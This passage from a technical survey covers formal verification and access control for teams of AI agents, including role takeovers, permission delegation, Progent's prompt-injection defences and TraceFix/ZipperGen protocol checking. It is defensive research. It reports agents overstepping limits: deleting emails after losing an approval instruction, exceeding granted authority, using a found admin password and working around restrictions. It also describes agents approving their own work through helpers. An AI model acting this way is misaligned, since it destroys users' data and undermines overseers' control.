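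That last rule prevents work from starting with half a team, but it also lets one stalled member block everyone. An agent team using this rule would need a takeover that disconnects the stalled member. ReCiPe describes a given set of agents, each with finitely many states, so it helps with changing links but doesn't provide a proof that holds regardless of the number of helpers.

Another approach restricts how people write the programs. Session types describe the order and kind of messages on a channel, and a compiler rejects programs that don't follow the description. In 2011 Pierre-Malo Deniélou and Nobuko Yoshida extended session types to roles that any number of participants can join and leave during a session. The type describes a role such as "tester" once, however many agents hold it.

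A choreography is a single program for the whole team, from which a compiler produces a separate program for each participant. Because every send comes with its matching receive, the resulting programs can't deadlock. *Step in Tine* (Samuelson, Zou and colleagues, 2026) extends a choreographic language with modern features so that programs can start new processes, and proves in Lean, a proof checker, that they still can't deadlock.

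The main difficulty is that a helper may end too early. A function can safely start a worker each time someone calls it, give the worker a task and return the result. But if the program starts the worker first and returns a function that will use it later, the worker may have ended by the time someone calls the function, and the caller waits forever. The compiler accepts the first version and rejects the second. An agent team makes the same mistake if B tells D to send questions to a helper that has already stopped.

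Samuelson and colleagues also assume that a local computation gives the same result wherever it runs. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a designer would have to call the model once and send the answer to every agent that needs it. The compiler also needs the code for any new process in advance, although the program can determine during the run whether to start that process.

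### When a parent writes the prompt

A parent agent often writes a helper's prompt during the run, so two helpers may behave quite differently. A proof can still model them as copies of one template, because the template only has to list the actions that the orchestration layer allows, as in the proofs that treat the language model as unpredictable.

Whatever its prompt, a helper in the pool can ask for the lock, take it, return it or stall. Even if the prompt tells the helper to ignore the lock, the codebase rejects writes made without it, so the proof holds.

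This approach stops working if the parent can choose more than the wording. A parent that picks from a fixed list of tools still creates only finitely many kinds of helper, but ten optional tools allow 1,024 combinations. If the parent can write new tools or give the helper an unrestricted command line, no finite template describes everything the helper might do. Esparza notes that if each process is as powerful as a Turing machine, the problem is undecidable even for a single copy. The designer then has to rely on checks outside the helper, such as the epoch check in the codebase.

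Prompts can also defeat the purpose of a property without violating it. Suppose B writes a patch and starts a helper with instructions to test the patch and record a pass. The helper didn't write the patch, so the independent tester property holds, but B has in effect approved its own work. To prevent this, the orchestration layer can label every helper with the original agent it descends from and require the tester's label to differ from the author's. The team of four needs only four labels, however many helpers it starts, so counting still works.

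### Limiting depth, width and budget

Designers can avoid much of this theory by limiting how many helpers a team can start. OpenClaw's defaults, for example, limit nesting depth, children per agent and the number of helpers running at once. Some of these limits help verification much more than others.

Limiting only how many helpers each agent can start does very little. Even with a limit of one, the team can form an endless chain in which each helper talks to its parent and its child, and that chain can serve as the Turing machine's tape.

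A limit on depth is more useful. Bloem and colleagues survey networks in which each process can broadcast only to its neighbours. If paths that never visit the same process twice have a limited length, it is decidable whether any process can reach a bad state. In a tree five levels deep below the main agent, no such path has more than ten links, however many children each agent has. But whether a process can reach a state infinitely often is still undecidable, so a depth limit doesn't make liveness checkable.

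Limiting how many helpers exist at once makes the model finite, provided the template is finite, so a model checker can in principle check both safety and liveness. With eight slots and a ten-state template, each slot has eleven possible states, including empty, which gives about 214 million combinations if each slot has a name. Recording only how many slots are in each state reduces this to 43,758.

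The limit can itself cause a deadlock. Suppose eight helpers fill all the slots and each needs to start another helper before it can finish. If waiting parents keep their slots, none can continue. Reserving at least one slot for each level of the tree prevents this. Helpers at the lowest level can't start others, so they finish and free their slots, which lets the level above finish, and so on up the tree. This assumes the orchestration layer serves requests in order and replaces helpers that stall.

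Limits also make a system somewhat less flexible. A large job may need a ninth helper. A designer who raises the limit has to rerun the check, whereas the h + f proof holds for any limit. A limit on total spending guarantees that every run ends, but possibly with the work unfinished.

Takeovers make the limit uncertain, because the orchestration layer can't always detect whether an old helper has stopped. If stale helpers keep their slots, a few crashes can fill the pool with helpers that no longer exist. If they give up their slots, more than eight helpers may be running at once. It is safer to free the slots and rely on the h + f proof, which holds for any number of stale helpers, but the budget then has to cover the tokens those helpers keep using.

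## Who may do what after roles change

The proof for the helper pool assumes that a helper without the lock can't write to the codebase. That assumption fails if a helper can get write access some other way, for example from an agent that passes on its own password. So the designer also needs to know which permissions each agent could obtain through any series of role changes and handovers. Operating-system researchers studied the same problem for users and files in the 1970s and found that its difficulty depends on the rules for passing on permissions.

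### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represented permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, which can act, such as a running program or an agent. Each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects are objects too, because one subject can have rights over another. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has to the object. Without the columns for the agents themselves, the team of four might look like this:

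| | Patch 7 | Test record | Main codebase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the planner | read | read | read |
| B, the coder | read, write | read | read |
| C, the tester | read | read, write | read |
| D, the committer | read | read | read, merge |

A command changes the table by checking that certain rights are present and then performing a fixed list of basic operations. Each operation adds or removes one right, or creates or destroys one subject or object. For example, a handover command might check that A has the right to reassign D and E, then remove "merge" from D's row and add it to E's. Commands have no loops and can't check that a right is absent.

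The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right in a cell of the access matrix that didn't have it. This covers the worst case because agents may issue commands in any order, like the checks that treat a language model as unpredictable. The designer first removes subjects trusted not to give the right away, because otherwise the answer is usually a trivial yes.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can answer this question in every case. Like the proof about unlimited helpers, theirs simulates a Turing machine, but it stores the tape in the access matrix. Each subject's rights over itself record one cell, and an "own" right over the next subject keeps the cells in order. Each command performs one move of the machine, creating a new subject if the head runs past the end of the tape. A particular right appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches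 its final state. The rules for passing on rights are enough to make the problem undecidable, even if the agents compute nothing.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, points out that the original definition oddly counts a right as leaked even if a subject merely loses it and gets it back. If a committer handed over its role and later resumed it, that would count as a leak. The paper shows that a more natural version of the question, whether a particular agent can ever get a particular right it lacked at the start, is also undecidable.

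### Restrictions that give an answer

Some restrictions on the commands make the question decidable. The table combines results from Harrison and colleagues with others listed in the lecture slides *Decidability* (2014).

| Restriction | Can a program always answer? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Commands never remove or destroy anything | No |
| Commands never create anything | Yes, but it can take exponential time |
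| Each command performs one basic operation | Yes |
| Each command checks at most one right and never destroys anything | Yes |

If no new agents or objects can be created, the number of possible tables is finite. With four agents and three other objects, the table has four rows and seven columns. Three kinds of right put three yes-or-no entries in each cell, which makes 84 entries and about 2 × 10²⁵ possible tables. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time.

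If each command performs only one operation, a command that creates a helper can't also give it rights or link it to its parent. New helpers are therefore interchangeable, so a checker needs to consider only one. For the same four agents and three objects, any possible leak can occur within 121 commands. But this restriction rules out most useful systems, as Harrison and colleagues acknowledged. Even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations. The handover from D to E also takes two, and splitting it into two commands would briefly leave the team with either two committers or none.

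The take-grant model, also from 1976, lets agents create any number of new agents, with any rights over them, but fixes the rules for passing on rights. An agent with the "take" right over another agent can copy any of that agent's rights, and an agent with the "grant" right over another can give it copies of its own rights. Agents can also give up their own rights. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, a program can answer the safety question for this model in time proportional to the size of the system.

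Suppose D can merge and has the take right over C, while C has no rights over D. It may seem that rights can only pass from C to D, but C can get the right to merge if D cooperates:

1. C creates a helper, H, with take and grant rights over it.
2. D takes C's grant right over H.
3. D grants H the right to merge.
4. C takes the right to merge from H.

If every participant can act, an agent can therefore get a right whenever a chain of take and grant links, pointing in any direction, connects it to an agent that already has the right. A program can check this just by following the links.

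With a restricted delegation language such as the take-grant rules, a designer can quickly determine whether a right can spread, but in a well-connected team the answer will nearly always be yes. The take-grant rules also can't express a condition like "only to agents that didn't write the patch", so a system limited to them can't enforce it.

### When roles assign roles

Most organisations attach permissions to roles instead of individuals. In *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues studied systems in which administrators can change who holds each role. An assignment rule can require someone to already hold certain roles and not hold others, and some roles can be mutually exclusive.

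With all these features, deciding whether someone can ever reach a given role is PSPACE-complete. If nobody can lose a role, the problem becomes NP-complete, because each person can gain each role only once, which keeps the sequences of role changes short. It takes linear time if no rule requires the absence of a role and no roles are mutually exclusive. Having one role then never prevents someone from gaining another, so a program can keep adding roles until no more can be added.

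An agent team will usually need the features that make verification slow in the worst case, since even a rule that no agent may be coder and tester at once makes two roles exclusive. But the worst case may be rare. A model checker that Jha and colleagues ran on a desktop computer with 512 MB of memory solved a randomly generated case with 25 roles and 79 rules in 73 seconds.

Their analysis assumes that administrators' own roles don't change, but in an agent team, the planner might assign roles and then be replaced. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato proved in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that if k roles let their holders assign or remove roles, checking whether a user can reach a given role only requires tracking changes to k + 1 users at a time. These are that user and at most one key administrator for each of the k roles. Everyone else can keep their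 original roles without affecting the result.

If only the planner can assign roles, the checker needs to track only two agents at a time. With four roles that agents can hold in any combination, each agent has 16 possible states, so a pair has 16 × 16 = 256, while 1,000 agents have 16¹⁰⁰⁰. In tests on a hospital's policy, Ferrara and colleagues reduced the number of users to check from 1,092 to at most 19. The result covers which roles an agent can reach, but not what it did in its earlier roles.

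### The coder who becomes the tester

Separation of duty is the principle that no single person should control every step of a sensitive task. Jha and colleagues give the example of a bank where nobody can be a loan officer and a cashier at once, and where moving someone between these roles takes at least two administrators. Even so, an employee could approve a loan as a loan officer, change roles and pay out the same loan as a cashier.

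In the team of four, B can likewise write patch 7 as the coder and later approve it as the tester. This breaks the independent tester property without breaking any rule about current roles.

Commands can only check that a right is present, so adding a "wrote" right to the access matrix when B writes patch 7 wouldn't let the designer block B from testing it. A command could instead give every other agent the right to test the patch. This works for a fixed team but not for an unlimited number of helpers, because each command names a fixed number of subjects.

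A role-based system could permanently give B the role "author of patch 7", which would exclude the role "tester of patch 7". This records B's history in its current state, but it requires two new roles for every patch. It is usually simpler to have the orchestration layer check its log before accepting a test result, or to have a runtime monitor enforce the rule.

Edits create another loophole. If C corrects a typo in patch 7, the result is patch 8, and a simple log would list C as its only author. B could then approve what is almost entirely its own work. Patch 8 should therefore inherit patch 7's authors. But if all four agents edit the patch, no agent on the team can test it, and the orchestration layer has to bring in a new agent or ask a person.

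### What counts as the same agent

Separation of duty among people makes fraud harder and helps catch mistakes, and a person's identity is a reasonable basis for dividing duties for both purposes. However, an agent's identity, context and model can change separately.

| Who tests B's patch | New identity | No access to B's reasoning | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| B after a role change | No | No | No |
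| B after its context is cleared | No | Yes | No |
| E, continuing from B's context | Yes | No | No |
| A new agent on the same model | Yes | Yes | No |
| A new agent on another model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A check based only on identity would reject B even after its context is cleared, but accept E even with B's full context. To catch mistakes, the check should do the opposite, because E has read B's reasons for thinking the patch correct and may well accept them, while B with an empty context is much like any new agent on the same model.

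It is safer to attach authorship to both identity and context, so that any agent that receives B's context, or a summary of it, counts as an author of B's patches. The orchestration layer can enforce this with a label, provided it handles every transfer of context. For risky patches, the designer can also require a tester that runs on a different model.

Permissions should be checked again when an agent loses part of its context, because it may also lose the limits on its task. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete but wait for her approval. That instruction apparently disappeared when the agent condensed its context, and the agent started deleting emails. Zava's *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (2026) recommends treating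 every reset as a new session, in which the surrounding system reloads the task and its permissions before the agent can use a tool. It cites an OpenAI report of an agent that, after a reset, wrote scripts for an unrelated malicious email task but never ran them.

A successor should thus inherit its predecessor's prohibitions automatically, but receive permissions only when the orchestration layer grants them again.

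### Credentials that can only shrink

Macaroons, a type of credential that a team led by Google researchers published in 2014, let a holder add restrictions but not remove them. The issuing service computes a signature s₀ = H(k, id), where k is its secret key, id identifies the credential and H is a function that is impractical to reverse. To add a restriction c₁, the holder computes s₁ = H(s₀, c₁) and passes on s₁ without s₀. The recipient can add another restriction in the same way, but can't recover s₀ to remove the first one. The service knows k, so it can recompute the chain of signatures and check every restriction.

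B could give a helper a credential that works only for test files, only until 15:00 and only in epoch 33. The helper could pass on a narrower version, but not a broader one. With delegation restricted in this way, the designer can show by induction that no credential in the chain allows anything that B's original didn't, however many helpers there are.

C has never had the right to merge, however, so it can't become committer by narrowing its own credential. The orchestration layer has to issue C a new credential and stop D from using its old one. Revocation works immediately if every tool checks a current list of revoked credentials. Expiry works even when a tool can't reach that list, but it leaves D with access until the deadline. If credentials last ten minutes, an eight-hour job needs 48 renewals, and an outage at the service that issues them soon stops the whole team. A tool that checks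 fencing tokens can reject D before its credential expires.

D can also give its credential to another agent, since anyone who has a basic macaroon can use it. The password manager 1Password reduces this risk by keeping credentials outside the model and granting permissions when a task needs them, according to Anthony (2026) in *1Password limits AI agent access with task-based verification*.

Tools also need to distinguish one agent from another. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026), an agent can act as the employee it works for or under its own identity, and this is decided separately for each tool server. If B and C both act as the same employee, the tool can't tell whether the author and the tester are different agents.

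### Progent's measured results

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a policy. The policy is a set of rules about tools and their arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. The system blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

Before applying a policy update, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true. The solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows and P′ is the new policy. If so, the update only narrows the agent's permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the update needs approval. A malicious email might trick the language model into proposing broader permissions, but it can't make the solver classify them as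 narrower.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads.

| | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These tests used GPT-4o and approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee about approval did not contribute to the results. Most of the benefit came from starting with a narrow policy, which alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

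Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a team of one coordinator and six specialists, where it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But all seven agents shared one policy, so the test doesn't show how well Progent handles different permissions for different roles.

Progent can also give each agent its own policy, which could help with separation of duty. After B writes patch 7, the orchestration layer could forbid B from approving it. This policy change needs no approval because it only narrows B's permissions. If B becomes the tester, its new policy allows calls that the old one didn't, so the change counts as an expansion. Progent applies prohibitions before permissions, so the ban still works if the new policy includes it. Any later update that lifted the ban would need approval.

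*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent covers only tool calls and that its guarantees depend on correct policies. B might still persuade C in conversation to approve a bad patch. The paper also warns that malicious tool results could cause an update that loosens the policy. The solver check flags such changes, but this helps only if someone reviews them.

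### Asking again when the task changes

An agent can exceed its authority while still pursuing the goal it was given. Suppose agent C has to test a patch but the test server is down, so C finds an administrator's password and uses it to restart the server. C's goal is still to test the patch, but its task now includes running a server. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes that the surrounding system reauthorise an agent whenever its task materially changes, instead of letting the agent decide whether the new action is allowed. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of cases, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to them.

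A material change is hard to define. The orchestration layer can easily detect a new role, a context reset or a request for broader permissions, but not an agent using its existing permissions for a different purpose, such as a customer-service agent that starts sending advertisements. A second language model could look for such changes, but it would sometimes miss them and sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

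Waiting for a person's approval delays the task. Only 6% of policy updates in Progent's tests on AgentDojo needed approval, which Shi and colleagues consider a low burden. But if a long task involves 50 updates and each has an independent 6% chance of needing approval, the task will need three approvals on average and has a 95% chance of needing at least one. If a person takes 20 minutes to respond to each request, that adds an hour on average. An agent running overnight might wait until morning, and people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them.

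Rejecting every expansion of permissions avoids the wait but blocks tasks that need new ones. Blocked agents may also look for ways around the restriction, as they did in the experiment by Dantas and colleagues. Routine role changes shouldn't need human approval. An ordinary program can approve them if the log contains the new assignment and the agent's history doesn't rule it out. People then only need to review requests for permissions that no role on the team already has.

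## Model checking a team's protocol before it runs: TraceFix

Agents that stay within their permissions can still get stuck waiting for one another. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, tested this with the dining philosophers, a classic problem in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs two forks to eat. When five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash acted simultaneously, 90% of runs ended in deadlock. None did when the prompt told some agents to reach for the left fork first and the others for the right. Three rounds of discussion before each move worked equally well, but a single round hardly helped. (The 90% may be somewhat too high, because it includes runs in which each agent held one fork but could still have put it down.)

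The model was the same each time, so the difference came from the protocol, which sets the rules for when agents send messages and use shared resources. An engineer can check a protocol before the team runs. In TraceFix, which Xia and colleagues presented in May 2026, a language model writes the protocol and a model checker searches it for errors.

### From a task description to a checked protocol

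TraceFix starts from a description of the task in ordinary language and works in six steps:

1. A language model writes a topology, which lists the agents, the locks they share and the channels between them. Each channel has a fixed set of labels for its messages, such as "passed" and "failed".
2. The model writes the steps that each agent follows, including when it sends or receives a message and when it takes or returns a lock.
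3. A model checker searches for a sequence of steps that breaks a rule.
4. If the checker finds one, the model uses it to correct the agents' steps, and the checker runs again. The topology stays the same.
5. TraceFix copies each agent's checked steps into its prompt.
6. During the run, a filter rejects any message or lock request that the topology doesn't allow.

The model writes the agents' steps in PlusCal, a language that resembles ordinary pseudocode. A translator converts them into TLA+, a formal language that describes a system as states and transitions. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, then searches the states. In the team of four, the part for C, the tester, might look like this in simplified form:

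```
receive(patch from B);
either send("passed" to D);
or     send("failed" to B);
```

TLC explores both messages, combined with every order in which the other agents might act.

TLC checks the same main rules for every task. No two agents may hold the same lock at once, and the team may not deadlock. When all the agents have finished, every lock must be released and every message read. For the team of four, these rules cover the no-deadlock property, and they cover the single committer property if the designer represents the committer role as a lock. They don't cover the tested merge property, but a designer could add it as another invariant.

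TLC's search is exhaustive only for a fixed number of agents and a limited number of unread messages per channel. The default limit is three, and TLC reports a fourth message as a violation. Xia and colleagues also tried limits of five and seven on five hard tasks with many channels. Four tasks passed at every limit. The fifth, a workshop with seven agents, exceeded the five-minute time limit even with three messages per channel. TLC can finish checking some hard tasks in time only after the language model lowers the message limit or simplifies how agents retry. In those cases, TLC may have checked a simpler protocol than the task needs.

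### A deadlock after 97 steps

In one of the hardest tasks, seven agents produce a survey paper. Four researchers each cover a topic, a data analyst makes the figures, a reviewer checks the sections and an editor assembles the paper. In the first protocol, the analyst answered one request from each researcher and then stopped. TLC found a run of 97 steps that ended in deadlock:

1. The analyst answers all four researchers and stops.
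2. The reviewer asks the fourth researcher to revise a section.
3. That researcher requests new figures and waits for the analyst.
4. The reviewer waits for the revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval.

The language model rewrote the analyst's steps so that the analyst accepts requests in any order, records which researchers have finished, and stops only when they all have. The reviewer had a similar fault because it counted approvals, and it needed a similar repair. TLC then searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

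Takeovers can cause the same error. Suppose C expects three patches and stops after testing them. If a new coder takes over from B and submits the third patch again, C won't test it, and the new coder waits forever.

### Results on 48 tasks

Xia and colleagues tested TraceFix on 48 tasks of their own design, with three to seven agents each. The tasks covered 16 scenarios, such as parallel software builds and drug discovery, at three levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the protocols. Thirty of them (62.5%) passed TLC's check the first time, and the other 18 passed after at most four repairs. Only 4 of the 16 protocols for hard tasks passed the first time.

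Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repair attempts. The nine tasks that used locks but no messages all passed immediately, including a version of the dining philosophers with seven agents. Taking locks in a fixed order is a textbook technique that language models reproduce reliably. The errors came from messages combined with retries, branches or multi-step exchanges. Reassigning roles will probably lead to more of these errors, because takeovers add more of all three.

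Each final check took less than a minute, and half took less than a second. Writing, checking and repairing a protocol took about ten minutes per task on average and cost $4.33.

Xia and colleagues tested whether the checking helped real runs by comparing protocols that had passed TLC's check with ones that had failed it, using the same filter for both on 15 tasks. With the failed protocols, 42 of 135 runs (31.1%) ended in deadlock or livelock, in which agents keep acting without making progress. With the protocols that passed, 19 of 135 (14.1%) did. The test needed a faulty protocol for each task, so the average benefit over all 48 tasks is probably smaller.

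One of the faulty protocols could deadlock because a developer agent could hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and another agent could hold the build server while waiting for the repository. None of the nine test runs with this protocol deadlocked, and the team met all its objectives when no faults were injected, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem. When Xia and colleagues made two tool calls fail, the team met only 70.8% of its objectives with the faulty protocol but still met all of them with the repaired one.

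### Fewer deadlocks but fewer finished jobs

A larger comparison of 3,456 runs covered all 48 tasks, two small OpenAI models and four runtimes, which are different ways of running the team:

- Filter: agents have the checked steps in their prompts, and the filter rejects anything outside the topology.
- Prompts only: agents have the same prompts and tools, but nothing checks their messages or lock requests against the topology.
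- Mediator: an intermediary handles all locks and messages for the agents, so they can't break the coordination rules.
- Chat: agents coordinate in a shared chat room, without locks or a protocol.

The table shows the results for the larger model, gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per runtime.

| Runtime | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Runs with deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
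| Filter | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompts only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but met every objective in only 44.7% of runs. In at least half of its runs, the team avoided deadlock but missed at least one objective. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator can't adapt when a tool fails unexpectedly, so the team often completes most of the job and then stalls on the last few objectives. With the filter, agents can find another way to do the work as long as they stay within the topology.

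Dantas and colleagues call this kind of loss the verifier tax. They recommend measuring the share of tasks that a system completes correctly without breaking a rule.

But enforcement doesn't always reduce completion. Teams with the filter finished more jobs than those with prompts alone, even though it rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run. Completion seems to depend on whether a blocked agent has another permitted way to continue. A designer who wants stricter enforcement should therefore specify in the protocol what agents do when something fails. For example, C could have a branch for an unavailable test server, in which it reports the problem to A and returns any locks. TLC would check that branch along with the others.

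With the smaller gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points under the filter and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points under the other two runtimes. This suggests that enforcement helps weaker models more, so the strongest current models may benefit less than the table shows.

### Adding a takeover to the model

TraceFix sets the agents and channels before the run, so its guarantee doesn't cover role changes. To cover a takeover, the designer has to add it to the model as extra transitions.

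This example covers only the last part of the team's work, in which D merges one patch. D waits, prepares the merge and writes it to the codebase, which gives three states and two transitions. The example then adds a spare agent, E, and a takeover that gives E the committer role. Because D may be slow rather than failed, the takeover must be possible in every state where D is committer, and D must be able to continue afterwards.

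The model now has 12 states. D is still committer in three of them, and the other nine combine D's three stages with E's. The number of transitions rises from 2 to 17. If the designer adds the rule that each patch goes in at most once, TLC finds a violation in five steps:

1. D prepares the merge.
2. The orchestration layer gives E the role.
3. E prepares the same merge.
4. E writes it.
5. D writes it too.

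The codebase can prevent this by rejecting both writes from an old epoch and patches it already contains. But a designer who assumes that D stops at the takeover would leave the last step, D's late write, out of the model. TLC would then miss that write, though it would still detect E repeating a merge that D had already finished.

The number of states grows quickly if E can also lose the role to another agent, which can lose it in turn. It grows more slowly if the model only counts how many former committers are at each stage, as in the proof for the helper pool.

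| Takeovers allowed | States if the model names every agent | States if it counts former committers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 39 | 30 |
| 3 | 120 | 60 |
| 10 | 265,719 | 858 |

These figures cover one role and one patch. In one TraceFix scenario that used locks but no messages, the number of states rose from 525 with three agents to 33,000 with five and 2.1 million with seven, about eightfold for each extra agent. The check with seven agents took 57 seconds. If the pattern continued, adding two spare agents would lengthen the check to about an hour.

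Spare agents also weaken the filter. If any of five agents can hold any role, the topology may need a channel from every agent to every other, 20 in all. Each would have to allow every role's labels. The filter would then let B, while still the coder, tell D that B's own patch had "passed", because B might become the tester later. A better design, which TraceFix doesn't use, would define channels between roles and have the filter check the orchestration layer's log for who currently holds each role.

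Even with fixed roles, the filter doesn't enforce the order of steps. C can send "passed" before it has received a patch, because the channel and label are both valid. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% of runs with deadlock or livelock to this gap, and they next plan to have the filter track each agent's position in the protocol. The filter also doesn't restrict calls to ordinary tools, so it wouldn't stop D from merging an untested patch, and it can't reject messages that agents exchange through undeclared channels, such as notes in a shared file.

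A designer could instead rerun TraceFix after every role change, but each run would take about ten minutes, too long for a team that changes often. Bollig and colleagues do have a faster way, though, to accept workflows that a model writes during a run. Checking the old and new protocols separately also leaves the switch between them unchecked. For example, if a "passed" message is waiting for D when E takes over and nobody forwards it, E never merges the patch, even if both protocols are correct.

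TraceFix doesn't check liveness. Xia and colleagues argue that a protocol can be correct even if it never ends, since a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting work. Leaving liveness unchecked is reasonable for reviews but risky for takeovers. If the timeout is too short, the orchestration layer may replace every committer before it finishes. The patch would then never go in, even though TLC would find no deadlock.

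TLC can also check liveness. TraceFix already declares every agent "fair", which means that an agent eventually takes a step that remains possible. A designer who limits the number of takeovers as well as failed tests could therefore use TLC to check that every task eventually finishes or goes to a person.

### Writing down liveness and fairness

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, do include liveness. They define 16 properties for a host agent, which splits a user's request into sub-tasks and assigns them, and 14 for the life of each sub-task. In their notation, AG means "in every state of every run" and AF means "eventually, whatever happens next". Two of the liveness properties are:

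- AG(request ⇒ AF response). Every request eventually gets a response.
- AG(created ⇒ AF(completed or error or cancelled)). Every sub-task eventually ends.

The fairness properties require that every call to another agent or tool eventually gets a response. Designers cannot guarantee that an outside agent will answer, but the orchestration layer can treat a timeout as a failed response.

The closest thing to a takeover is a state called "fallback selected". If a sub-task fails and has no retries left, the host agent can give it to another agent. But each sub-task is in only one state at a time, so the model can't represent D and E both working on it. Once the host agent marks D's attempt as failed, the model no longer includes D and so leaves out its late write.

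Some of the properties also conflict. The host agent may respond only after it has started every sub-task, and it may start a sub-task only when everything that sub-task depends on is complete. Suppose B's attempt to write a patch ends in a permanent error. The test depends on the patch, so it never starts, and the host agent can't respond to the user even to report the failure. This breaks the rule that every request gets a response. The host agent could avoid this by making a new plan without the test, but the designer would have to add that step.

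A model checker would probably find this conflict quickly, but Allegrini and colleagues don't report running one. In their case study, they explain how the properties would counter attacks such as hidden instructions in a prompt, and they leave checking real code to future work. The framework is therefore best used as a list of properties to consider, and designers still need to check each one against their own system.

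*Lean4Agent* (2026) represents a workflow as a graph in Lean. Its most basic checks confirm, for example, that the workflow can reach each step and that steps read and write data consistently. Like a compiler's checks, they don't explore the different orders in which several agents could act, so they wouldn't find the survey team's deadlock.

AgentVerify uses temporal logic to check an agent's use of memory and tools and its interactions with people. Its evaluation used only 15 synthetic scenarios, and Dantas and colleagues rate the study at high risk of bias. The scenarios test whether AgentVerify detects violations by individual agents, so they provide little evidence about teams whose members change roles.

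## Writing a new workflow while the system runs: ZipperGen

TraceFix has to search every new protocol for deadlocks and repair the ones it finds. Bollig and colleagues avoid this search by using a language in which nobody can write a protocol that deadlocks. Their system, ZipperGen, takes one description of what the whole team does and derives a separate program for each agent. A language model can therefore write a new workflow during a run, and the team can start on it as soon as it passes a syntax and type check.

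Deadlocks often arise because people write each agent's program separately. B's program may wait for a message that C's program never sends, even though neither program looks wrong by itself. In ZipperGen, as in a choreography, a single line describes both the send and the receive, so nobody can write one without the other.

### One chart for the whole team

ZipperGen's language builds on message sequence charts, a standard notation for drawing the messages in a run. Each participant has a vertical line, called a lifeline, on which time runs downwards. An arrow from one lifeline to another is a message. In a valid chart, every message that arrives has a sender, and no chain of dependencies leads from an event back to itself. A chart is complete if every message sent also arrives. A workflow with branches or loops describes many charts, one for each possible run.

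Bollig and colleagues add two constructs to this notation. An opaque action is a step, such as a language model call, a tool call or a person's approval, for which the workflow specifies only the input and output types. An owned decision is a branch or loop in which one named lifeline makes the choice.

Their main example has a planner, a human reviewer, an executor and an orchestrator. (This orchestrator is a participant that writes the final summary, not the orchestration layer.) In simplified notation, the workflow looks like this:

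```
do    Planner                    plan, needs_review = make_plan(task)
if    needs_review               (Planner decides)
      send  Planner -> Reviewer        plan
      do    Reviewer                   critique = review(plan)
      send  Reviewer -> Orchestrator   critique
else
      do    Planner                    note that nobody reviewed it
send  Planner -> Executor        plan
do    Executor                   result = carry_out(plan)
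send  Executor -> Orchestrator   result
do    Orchestrator               summary = combine(critique, result)
```

The planner sends the plan to the executor without waiting for the review, so the reviewer and the executor can work at the same time. Suppose each participant polls, handling whichever message arrives first. If the executor is faster than the reviewer, the orchestrator receives the result before any critique and can't tell whether the reviewer is still reading or the planner skipped the review. It may leave out the critique if it goes ahead, or wait forever for one that nobody is writing.

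ZipperGen prevents this by making the owner of each decision announce it to every participant whose next steps might depend on it. ZipperGen derives each participant's local program by a procedure called projection, which keeps only the lines that involve that participant and adds the announcements.

| Participant | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make the plan and decide whether it needs a review. Announce the decision to the reviewer and the orchestrator. If yes, send the plan to the reviewer. If no, note that nobody reviewed it. Then send the plan to the executor. |
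| Reviewer | Wait for the decision. If yes, receive the plan, review it and send the critique to the orchestrator. If no, stop. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the decision. If yes, receive the critique. Then receive the result and write the summary. |

Each sender has its own queue to each recipient. If the result arrives early, it stays in the executor's queue until the orchestrator has read the critique. The executor gets no announcement because it does the same thing in both cases.

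Some workflows can't work without announcements. Suppose A tosses a coin until it lands on tails, and B has to take one step for each head. A and B exchange no other messages, so B can't know when to stop unless A announces the result of every toss. Each decision takes at most one short message to each of the other participants. Projection also takes little computation, because the total length of the local programs grows only in proportion to the length of the workflow times the number of participants, and projection never has to search the team's possible states.

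### Agents that cross a boundary at different times

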